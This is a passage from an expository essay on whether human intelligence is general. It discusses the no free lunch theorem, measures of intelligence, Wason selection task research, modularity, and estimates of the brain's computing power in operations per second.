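Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of structure precise. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A typical list of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the list itself. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

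Most of the 2^(2^*n*) rules are therefore long lists of unrelated answers. Nobody can learn such a rule from examples, because the answers already seen provide no information about the others. They would have to memorise the whole list. If most of the problems outside the small share that humans can learn are like this, failing to learn them is little evidence that the mind is narrow. LeCun thinks people may also be missing real structure. In the podcast he compares what they miss to the motions of individual molecules in a gas, which physicists lump together as heat, and says those motions may well have a strong structure that people are "not wired to perceive". That is possible, but short programs are scarce, so only a tiny share of all possible rules can have such hidden structure.

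*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about, unlike most of those the no free lunch theorem covers, share a good deal of structure, so a learner that prefers simple explanations can succeed at many of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives evidence from machine learning. A language model trained only to complete text can forecast series of numbers about as well as models built for forecasting, and networks designed for recognising images have built-in preferences that also suit tables of data. These results would be very surprising if the theorem prevented wide-ranging learning in practice.

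Wolpert never claimed that all rules are equally likely in the actual world, and he uses equal weights only as a mathematical tool. But he replies that structure alone doesn't favour any particular learner. A method's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it is applied to, and a world could be highly structured in ways that suit a given method badly. Wolpert also proved that if one method beats another across some set of possible worlds, it must do correspondingly worse across all the others.

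The theorem shows that a brain needs built-in assumptions, called an inductive bias, to learn at all. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts this requirement and treats it as an observed fact that living things and machines often learn well. Their success is evidence that their biases fit the world reasonably closely, though no theorem guarantees that fit or rules it out.

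Both sides could accept the conclusion of *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies the range of tasks and how likely each one is. A person can be general over the tasks that arise in human life, science and industry without being general over all computable functions. LeCun is right that the brain is specialised, if this means only that it is adapted to a world with regularities. But a brain specialised in this way could still learn almost anything that such a world presents.

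### A scrambled eye

In his podcast interview, LeCun makes a better argument for specialisation than the count of rules. He imagines a surgeon who cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order, so the brain still receives all the same information. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the brain's visual area connect mostly to their neighbours, which helps because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart, at neurons with no connections between them.

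Nobody has done this experiment, but the prediction is plausible, and it does not rely on counting random rules. The scrambled pictures have as much structure as ordinary ones, but the brain would fail to learn them because its wiring does not suit them. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit would learn scrambled pictures exactly as well as ordinary ones, but it typically needs more examples to learn ordinary pictures than a network with local connections does. The human visual system can learn a narrower range of patterns, but this specialization lets it learn faster in the world as it is.

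But the answer depends on whether "the brain" means one sensory system or the whole person. A scientist with a computer and enough recordings from the scrambled fibres could work out their original order and restore the picture. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so fibres that are often active together probably come from neighbouring points. People can often learn to use reasoning and instruments to handle things they cannot perceive directly, such as radio waves and ultrasound. This is much slower than seeing and may fail for some problems, but it lets people do far more than their senses alone would allow.

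### Chess and aircraft

Chess is LeCun's main example of a task that people can learn but do badly, which he attributes to the brain's limited speed and memory. To choose a good move, a player has to consider possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, with the number of positions multiplying at every step. Computers can examine and store far more positions than people can. LeCun remarks in *Learning Abstractions* that nobody with a truly general intelligence would lose to a $30 gadget. He makes the same point about logarithms, which mathematicians once spent whole careers calculating by hand, and about the rules for solving integrals.

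These comparisons show that people are not the best at every task, but they show much less about how many tasks people can learn. The $30 gadget plays better chess than its owner, but it cannot learn draughts, let alone drive or keep accounts. Its owner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and go on improving for years. Similarly, a decathlete loses the 100 metres to a specialist sprinter but can still compete in nine other events. Chess would count against generality in practice only if people could not play it competently.

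Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the word "competently", since they think even Carlsen is good only by human standards. That is a reasonable point about Carlsen's skill, but an ability can be useful without being optimal, and almost no ability of any finite system is optimal. Hassabis made a similar concession when he said that Carlsen may not be strictly optimal, given his finite memory and limited time for each move.

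Hassabis's main reply was that people invented chess in the first place, and he also cited science and the 747. Such inventions are better evidence of the brain's range than a chess score. An aircraft designer must combine knowledge of air flow, metals, engines and navigation, and none of these subjects existed when the human brain took its present form. Inventing a game, understanding why machines play it better and building those machines also require abilities that no chess program has.

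The 747 is better evidence for what people can do together, with writing and tools, than for what one brain can do. Thousands of engineers invented it, using mathematics and records that earlier generations had built up over centuries. Even so, each engineer had to learn a share of that knowledge, and a society whose members could not learn new subjects would have had little to pass on.

The other weakness is that inventions are a biased sample, because a list of human achievements includes only things that humans turned out to be able to do. As LeCun points out, any problems that no human mind could even formulate would be missing from the list. Such problems may exist, but this is hard to test, since nobody can name one without having formulated it. The blind spots that people have discovered, such as their inability to see ultraviolet light or their weakness at chess, are ones they were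 able to find and often to work around.

### Two ways to measure intelligence

Whether humans count as general also depends on how one measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed the broader of two influential measures, universal intelligence, in 2007. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−*K*). Here *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs a 100-bit program gets about 10^-30.

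Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could do well across such a vast set of environments. This would be decisive if all environments had equal weight, but under Legg and Hutter's weights, a limited number of relatively simple environments make up almost the whole score. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not apply, and some agents can score much higher than others.

Nobody has worked out a human being's score on this measure, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment and *K*'s value depends on the programming language one chooses. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they would have to overcome practical difficulties before anyone could use the measure as a test. They also considered human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the definition of intelligence. A person could therefore fall far short of the maximum score and still have a wide range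 of skills.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a narrower measure in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. By this definition, a chess program that beats Magnus Carlsen but can never learn another game has almost no intelligence, despite its skill.

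Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", because it covers just the human range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a contradiction in terms. In ordinary English it is not, because "general" usually means covering a wide range. A general store does not stock every product, and a general practitioner refers some patients to specialists. People can disagree about how wide the range has to be.

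Chollet and Goldfeder's group hold similar views on the substance. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning systems that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they will not call it general and do not want to use human ability as the yardstick. They also describe people as capable of "quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", which is very nearly what Hassabis claims if "general" means general in practice.

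### How widely and how quickly people learn

LeCun's own examples of human learning are among the most favourable to Hassabis. He told the Columbia audience that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as Currin reports. In the podcast interview he said it takes 20 or 30 hours, and that most people learn without an accident. He also said that anyone can reach a certain level at an Atari video game in about 15 minutes, whereas the best comparable learning programs of the time needed about 80 hours of play to reach the same level, or about 320 times as long. A program that learned the strategy game StarCraft practised for the equivalent of 200 years.

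These are rough figures from talks, and the comparison with machines is out of date. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero could match human testers on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play. The human side of the comparison still holds, because people can become competent at unfamiliar activities as different as driving and video games in minutes or hours.

The 20 hours also leave out what the learner driver already knew. LeCun argues that people learn quickly because they already have a model of how the world works. Babies discover at around eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall. A teenager who has never driven knows, without having to try it, that a car will fall if it goes over a cliff. By the age of 17, someone has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning about objects, motion and other people. By Chollet's measure, which takes this experience into account,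 the driver learns less efficiently than the 20 hours suggest.

For the same reason, driving is a fairly easy test of generality. Cars obey the physics that people learn from infancy, and engineers designed the controls to suit human hands and feet. Algebra and computer programming are harder tests, because much less of what children learn by moving around applies to them. People do learn these subjects, but over years of schooling rather than hours of practice, and with very uneven results. How fast people learn a new task depends heavily on how much of it resembles something familiar.

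Time also limits each adult to mastering a few demanding skills, because someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon cannot spend the same ten years becoming a concert pianist. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that finite time and attention force people to specialise. But people specialise mainly by learning, and they can start from much the same point. A surgeon in Lagos, born with the same brain but raised differently, might have become a fisherman, a translator or an electrician.

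## Does having evolved for survival and reproduction make the brain a poor general reasoner?

Many writers on evolution doubt that the brain is built for general reasoning, even though people become surgeons and electricians, trades that none of their distant ancestors needed. The textbook chapter *Brain Computation* says that the brain evolved "to perform very specific functions related to animal survival and procreation". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* compares the mind to a Swiss Army knife, a set of separate tools. As the science writer Carl Zimmer explains the idea, our ancestors' survival did not depend on how well they did on abstract logic tests.

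Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, give the reasoning behind this view. With the conclusion that critics of the brain's generality often add, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, and favours survival only as a means to that.
2. Sound reasoning therefore spread only where it helped our ancestors to reproduce.
3. One mechanism rarely solves two different problems well, so selection produced a separate mechanism for each problem that kept recurring.
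4. The brain is therefore a collection of special-purpose tools.
5. People therefore reason badly about problems that their ancestors never faced.

Biologists broadly accept that the brain evolved for survival and reproduction. Selection could favour reasoning only as a means to those ends, but reasoning can help with them in many ways. A hunter who studies tracks has to infer which animal passed, how long ago and whether it was injured, and similar inferences help in finding water or guessing a rival's plans. People also spread from Africa into deserts, rainforests and the Arctic too quickly to evolve a separate mental mechanism for each new task, such as building kayaks. According to the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis, selection can favour general intelligence directly, because it helps animals cope with new or unpredictable conditions.

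Cosmides and Tooby argue that the mind needs separate mechanisms for different problems, just as a saw is no good for turning screws and a liver cannot pump blood. The circuits that a woman uses to choose food, for instance, would be poor at choosing a mate. They also argue that general methods such as formal logic contain no information about any particular subject, so a mind with nothing else would have too many possibilities to consider. Evolved mechanisms, they say, come with "crib sheets", or built-in knowledge about particular subjects. For example, babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled ones, and at two and a half months they are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another.

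These findings are good evidence that the mind is not a blank slate, which we would expect anyway from the no-free-lunch theorem. They don't show whether the brain also has general mechanisms that use the crib sheets. Cosmides and Tooby write that a system with more crib sheets can solve more problems, and they agree with the psychologist William James, who argued in 1890 that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

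### Four cards and a rule

Much of the debate about special-purpose reasoning concerns a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. Participants have to pick the cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other."

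| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, if it shows any number except 7 |
| G | No, because the rule says nothing about G |
| 7 | No, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 7 |
| 8 | Yes, if it shows an A |

The correct choice is A and 8. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that only about 10% of people choose it. Most choose A and 7, or A alone.

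People do far better at a version about drinking. They imagine being a police officer who enforces the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards show a beer, a Coke, a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the problem has the same "if P, then Q" form. Psychologists call rules about what people may or must do "deontic".

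In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments. The correct selection made up 19% of the four most common selections when the rule was abstract, 29% when it was about everyday facts and 64% when it was deontic, meaning about what is permitted or required. They counted at least 15 theories of how people approach the task, a number they call embarrassing for cognitive science.

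### A mechanism for catching cheats?

If people solved these problems with a general-purpose logic, the subject of the rule should make little difference. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that natural selection favoured a mechanism for spotting cheats, because people gain from exchanging favours only if they can avoid those who take a benefit and give nothing back. An under-age drinker has taken a benefit without meeting its condition, so on this account the drinking problem triggers the mechanism, while the problem with letters and numbers does not.

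People detect violations of social-exchange rules more often than violations of purely factual rules, and familiarity cannot explain the difference. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that 65% to 80% of people detect violations of social-exchange rules, including bizarre ones such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root". For purely factual rules, 5% to 30% do, even when the rule concerns something as ordinary as breakfast.

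People also look for cheats when this means choosing the logically wrong cards. One experiment used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Of the participants who took the employee's side, 75% correctly checked the person who had worked at the weekend and the person who had not had a day off. But 61% of those who took the employer's side checked the person who had *not* worked and the person who *had* taken a day off. Either of these people could be cheating the employer, though neither can break the rule as stated.

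In their most precise test, Cosmides and colleagues invented a tribal law requiring anyone who went out at night to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. Of 25 students, 80% chose the right cards. Only 52% did when the law applied to staying home at night, and 44% did when it applied to taking out the garbage. Cosmides and colleagues argue that only going out is a benefit worth cheating for. They also accept that there is a separate mechanism for hazards, because success on the garbage rule rose to 72% when garbage was dangerous in the story and the rock protected against it.

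This is a large difference for a change of two words. But about half of the students also succeeded with the laws that offered no benefit, several times the usual rate for abstract rules. Cosmides and colleagues can reply that some students imagined a benefit anyway. The students may also have done worse with a law about staying home because it seemed pointless, so they had less idea what breaking it would mean.

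### Or a way of understanding the question?

Sperber and colleagues think that most people who attempt the task interpret the rule as they would a remark in conversation, without reasoning about its logic, and stop at the first consequence that seems worth knowing. The easiest conclusion to draw from the rule about A and 7 is that some cards have both, so people turn over the A and the 7. They would choose correctly if they understood the rule as denying that any card has an A without a 7.

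This suggests a recipe for an easy version on any subject. The exception to the rule has to be easy to picture, it has to matter in the story, and somebody has to have a natural reason for stating the rule. Sperber and colleagues tested the recipe on students in France and Italy:

| Story | Rule that denies a striking exception | Correct | Comparison rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sect leader faces claims that his group includes virgin mothers | If a woman has a child, she has had sex | 78% | An abstract rule about letters and numbers | 26% |
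| A clerk is sure that bachelors won't volunteer to look after children | If a volunteer is male, he is married | 65% | If a volunteer is male, he is dark-haired | 16% |
| A prince boasts that his free-market country has no serious economic problems | If a person is of working age, this person has a job | 70% | If a person is older than 65, this person is without a job | 25% |

A fourth experiment used letters and numbers again. A machine prints cards, and the rule is that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. In one version, the machine had been printing some 6s with an A, and the man in charge says he has repaired it. A card with a 6 and an A now matters, because it would mean the machine is still broken. Such a card is also easy to picture, because every card has either a 4 or a 6 and either an A or an E. In this version, 57% of participants chose correctly, compared with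 38% when only one of these two aids was present and 5% when neither was.

Each version had only 17 to 27 participants, but the differences are large. Nobody in the stories takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it. A high score on the task is therefore weak evidence of a cheat detector. Sperber and colleagues explain the day-off result in the same way. In their account, someone who takes the employer's side infers an unstated second half of the bargain, that anyone who takes a day off must have worked at the weekend, and then checks that rule logically.

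Sperber and colleagues accept that people may have an evolved ability to detect cheats, but say the card task cannot show whether it exists, because ordinary comprehension could produce the same choices. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, strengthened this case by getting people to choose different cards for the same rule, both when they treated it as a fact and when they treated it as an obligation. Cosmides, Tooby and a colleague had replied in 2000 that a specialised mechanism, once triggered, takes over from general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answered that their opponents had confused the real task with a much simpler one of sorting cases into categories.

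A recent replication does not settle the disagreement. Yang, Liang and Wang (2025), in *Can followers detect political leaders who cheat?*, gave 306 people in China one of three versions of the task. About 44% succeeded when the rule was that a village head who cuts welfare spending must first hold a public meeting, compared with 13% when the rule linked such cuts to conservative views and 1% when it concerned codes on student documents. In a second study, success on the meeting rule rose from 45% to 60% when the story said that some village heads had pocketed the savings, and fell to 26% when the heads could gain nothing.

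These results count against familiarity as an explanation, and against a single logical ability that works equally well on every subject. They are less useful for choosing between cheat detection and comprehension, because corruption also makes a violation matter more. The version without personal gain also differed in that nobody in the office knew whether meetings were compulsory, so participants were to find out what other villages usually did. They therefore had less reason to think of a missing meeting as a violation.

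Choosing A and 7 may even be a sensible habit. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, argue that people look for the evidence they expect to be most informative. To test whether all ravens are black, it is far better to look at ravens than to search the world's countless non-black things for a raven. Even with the four cards, checking only the A can usually give the right verdict. Suppose the A card and the 8 card each have an independent 50% chance of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the A is wrong only if the A card obeys the rule and the 8 card breaks it, which happens a quarter of the time.

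People can also learn to do better. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a larger report on the same 228 experiments, which found that people who repeat the task with feedback switch to looking for exceptions. A mind unable to reason about an abstract "if" could not make this switch. The 10% success rate reflects first attempts by people with no training and little reason to care about the answer.

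### How much of the mind consists of modules?

Psychologists often call a special-purpose mental mechanism a "module". In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined the term strictly, as a mechanism that handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and cannot use what the person knows. His evidence included visual illusions, such as two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, which still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

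Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that reasoning is not, because a fact about any subject may be relevant to a question about any other. A doctor puzzled by a fever may find the explanation in the patient's travels, job or pet parrot, which a module with access only to medical facts would miss.

Cosmides and Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning, a view called "massive modularity". They describe the brain as a collection of small dedicated computers, joined by further circuits that combine their results. Fodor objected in 2000 that a cheat detector can start work only after something else has recognised a social exchange. Buying a theatre ticket, returning a favour and sharing a hunter's catch look and sound very different, so whatever recognises them all as exchanges must handle a far wider range of information than the detector does. Cosmides and colleagues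 include a system for this job in their theory, but including it does not show how a narrow mechanism could do the job.

Many defenders of massive modularity now use "module" more loosely, for any part with a specialised function, even one that draws on knowledge from elsewhere in the brain or is shaped by learning. This version is easier to defend, but it conflicts much less with general reasoning. In their 2010 paper, Cosmides and colleagues accept that people also have a few general-purpose tools. Sperber, who criticised their work on the card task, is himself a prominent defender of massive modularity.

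Even if every part of the brain were specialised, the whole could still be general. An ordinary computer processor has one circuit for adding, another for comparing numbers and others for fetching data. None of these circuits is a general-purpose computer, but together they can run any program that fits in memory. *Brain Computation* gives a biological example. A cat without a forebrain can still walk with slight assistance and lift its feet over small obstacles, because circuits in its spinal cord control the movements. The forebrain can combine these skills into more complicated behaviour. Similarly, a person making a sandwich combines familiar movements, keeps track of which steps are done and adjusts if the jar lid sticks.

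### Test scores, mice and the multiple-demand network

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even ones as different as vocabulary and picture puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, called *g*, which typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in scores across a varied set of tests. If the mind were a set of unrelated tools, we might expect skill with one to be only weakly related to skill with another.

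Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, asked whether other animals show the same pattern. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, though they wanted further tests before treating a statistical factor as a real ability. In one experiment, 56 mice attempted five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and avoiding a bright light. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their results.

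Several commentators thought even this cautious reading went too far. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also question whether it makes sense to rank species by cognitive ability.

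The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had explained the problem a century earlier. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share about 25. If a score is the sum of the abilities used, the correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. The scores would yield a strong general factor even though no general ability exists. Even abilities with no parts in common could be correlated, because nutrition, disease and many genes affect the whole brain. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs for similar reasons.

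But Thomson's model gives little support to massive modularity, because each of its small abilities contributes to half of all the tests, so none is specialized for a single task. The explanation based on health and genes fits narrow modules better. Correlations between scores can't show which explanation is right, so studying the brain itself is a better way to find out.

The neuroscientist John Duncan named a set of brain regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active during many kinds of difficult task the "multiple-demand network". In 2013 he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people during seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering positions and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In each person, largely the same regions responded more strongly to the harder version of nearly every task.

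Evidence from brain damage is consistent with the idea that these regions support general problem-solving. In a 2010 study of 80 patients, those who had lost more tissue in these regions had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not predict this loss. Experiments on monkeys show how such tissue can serve many tasks. When monkeys learned to sort computer-generated pictures into cats and dogs, many neurons in the frontal cortex began to signal the category. After researchers regrouped the pictures and retrained one of the monkeys, neurons there signalled the new categories instead.

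The network may maintain the current goal and direct attention while specialised regions handle vision, memory and speech. A mechanism that did this for arithmetic, maps and word games alike would still be general, and a collection of independent tools would have no such mechanism.

### What a trait was selected for and what it can do

People who claim that humans reason badly about new problems confuse what a trait evolved to do with everything it can do. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, but its first big job was a set of calculations for the hydrogen bomb. To find out what else ENIAC could do, someone had to look at how it worked or try it on another task, because its intended purpose didn't settle the question.

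Cosmides and Tooby also distinguish between what an ability evolved for and what people can now use it for. Our ancestors evolved a good sense of balance because they walked on two legs, and people can now use it to surf and skateboard. They see mathematics, driving and computer use as by-products of circuits that evolved for other problems.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued around 1870 that people in hunter-gatherer societies have brains nearly as capable as those of scholars, far beyond what he thought their lives required. He concluded that selection alone could not have produced the human mind. But he underestimated how much thought those lives require, and he wrongly assumed that selection can produce only the abilities it directly favours. The ability to learn calculus, for example, is a by-product of selection for other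 abilities.

The abilities a brain gains as by-products of evolution have limits. Worms, crows and chimpanzees also have brains that evolved for survival and reproduction, and none of them can learn calculus. Since every animal's brain evolved this way, that fact alone cannot show how general any particular brain is.

### Reading with an old visual system

Reading is a good test case because humans can't have evolved to do it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people never learned to read. Yet written words activate roughly the same small region at the base of the left hemisphere in practised readers of very different scripts. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call it the visual word form area.

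Damage in or around this region can take away reading and little else. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could speak, recognise objects and write, but could not read what he had written. Researchers look for a dedicated location and a selective loss when they want to show that something is an evolved module. Cosmides and colleagues, for example, cite brain damage that impaired reasoning about social exchange but spared reasoning about precautions. Reading shows that learning can also produce a specialised circuit, so such evidence cannot establish that a circuit evolved for its task. Burkart and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing modules that develop automatically from those that people acquire through practice.

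Dehaene's explanation is "neuronal recycling", in which a new skill takes over circuits that already do something similar and are flexible enough to change. The future reading region suits this because it already distinguishes fine shapes and is well connected to language areas. In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 had never learned to read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly the region responded to written words. Its response to faces was somewhat weaker in people who could read, which suggests that words had taken over some of its capacity. Most of the changes also appeared in those who had learned as adults.

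The visual system's evolved tendencies still affect how people read. A predator is equally dangerous whether it faces left or right, so the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object. This is why children learning to read often confuse *b* with *d*. Writing has also adapted to the visual system. In a 2006 comparison of about a hundred writing systems, the most common arrangements of strokes, such as those in L and T, were also the most common arrangements of edges in natural scenes.

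Someone who thinks the brain is specialised could fairly argue that people read well because they invented scripts to suit their eyes. Nobody reads barcodes fluently, although they carry information as letters do. But someone with a table of the code can still decode a barcode slowly, stripe by stripe.

### Why hard things can feel easy

Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could already play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is so recent that people are not yet very good at it. Abstract thought feels difficult because people do it with machinery that evolved for other things.

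Seeing feels easy, and people greatly underestimate the work it takes, because none of that work reaches consciousness. Cosmides and Tooby point out that watching one's mother walk by takes separate circuits for shape, motion, distance and colour, and others to identify her as a human being and recognise her face.

Moravec's paradox is better evidence about how much effort tasks take people than about whether people can do them. Walking takes an adult almost no effort and algebra takes a great deal, much as children learn to speak without lessons but need years of them to read. Goldfeder and colleagues take the paradox as a clear sign that human generality is an illusion, but people do learn algebra, so the difference in effort does not show the limits of what they can do. The paradox also described machines that followed rules written by programmers. Machines have since become much better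 at vision by learning from millions of examples, which partly make up for lacking the long evolution that animals had.

Evolution also helps explain some persistent biases. Cosmides and Tooby note that people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, even though sockets are more dangerous in most American communities. People can still learn to recognize dangers they didn't evolve to fear, as electricians do with live wires.

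Reasoning about probability shows the same mixture of weakness and flexibility. Suppose 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Many people, including doctors, guess that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer. Counting cases gives the right answer. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 positive results, or about 8%, come from women with cancer.

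In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems like this one. The students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that minds evolved to deal with counts, because our ancestors learned about risks by seeing one case after another. Other psychologists think that counts make it easier to see which group is part of which. Under either explanation, people who do badly with percentages can learn to turn them into counts and get the answer right.

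## How are computations-per-second estimates of the brain made?

We can't tell how much computing people's brains do from how well they reason, and we can't measure it directly because a brain has no counter that advances with each operation. Every estimate therefore starts from something scientists can measure, such as the size of the retina, the number of synapses or the energy the brain uses, and relies on assumptions to convert it into operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range of published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so the highest is ten million billion times the lowest.

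Carlsmith reviewed four methods in 2020. The functional method takes the computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method multiplies the number of signals that pass between neurons by the computing needed to model each one. The energy method estimates how many operations the brain's power supply could support, and the communication method starts from how much information neurons pass to one another.

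### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits the functional method because neuroscientists understand it fairly well and engineers have written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats it as a detector of edges and motion. Each of the eye's million or so nerve fibres carries signals about one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

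1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on the choice of multiplier. Moravec also says the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure.

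Even the ratio of volumes is doubtful. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At the thickness he gives, its volume would be about 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only about 2,700 times as large. His method would then give about 3 × 10^12 computations per second, close to the result from counting neurons.

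One argument for a larger multiplier is that a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of synapses, far more than most cells in the retina, and so may do more computation. But about three quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs each.

One of Moravec's two cross-checks used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves with chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain's power were 10^16 instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be about 1 in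 3,300, which seems no less plausible.

The other check uses memory. Moravec observed that computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches his 100 million MIPS. One byte per synapse is a guess, however, and other guesses give very different results. On the *About the Author* page of the website for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil put the memory requirement at only about 20 billion bytes. By Moravec's rule, a brain with that much memory would need just 20,000 MIPS, or 2 × 10^10 instructions per second.

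The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already made a similar calculation from the retina in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed that producing the signal on each of the million fibres takes about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second. This gives 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's later figure for the retina. Merkle then scaled by the number of neurons. His sources put the number in the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, so he multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Moravec's 10^14 is at the top of this range, but if both retina figures are scaled using the modern count of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's gives about 10^13 and Moravec's just under 10^12.

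Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones. The retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and it is unclear how much computing would be needed to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher totals than Moravec's method, though Carlsmith considers them weak evidence. The engineer Eric Drexler made a broader comparison and got a fairly low figure. According to AI Impacts, he matched several AI systems with brain functions of similar scope and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

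### Counting signals at synapses

The mechanistic method multiplies three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike = operations per second.

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Multiplying this rate by the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one arrival gives the estimate. In the simplest model, the computer does one addition, adding the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. A more realistic model also tracks how the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. The low values multiply to 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high values to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

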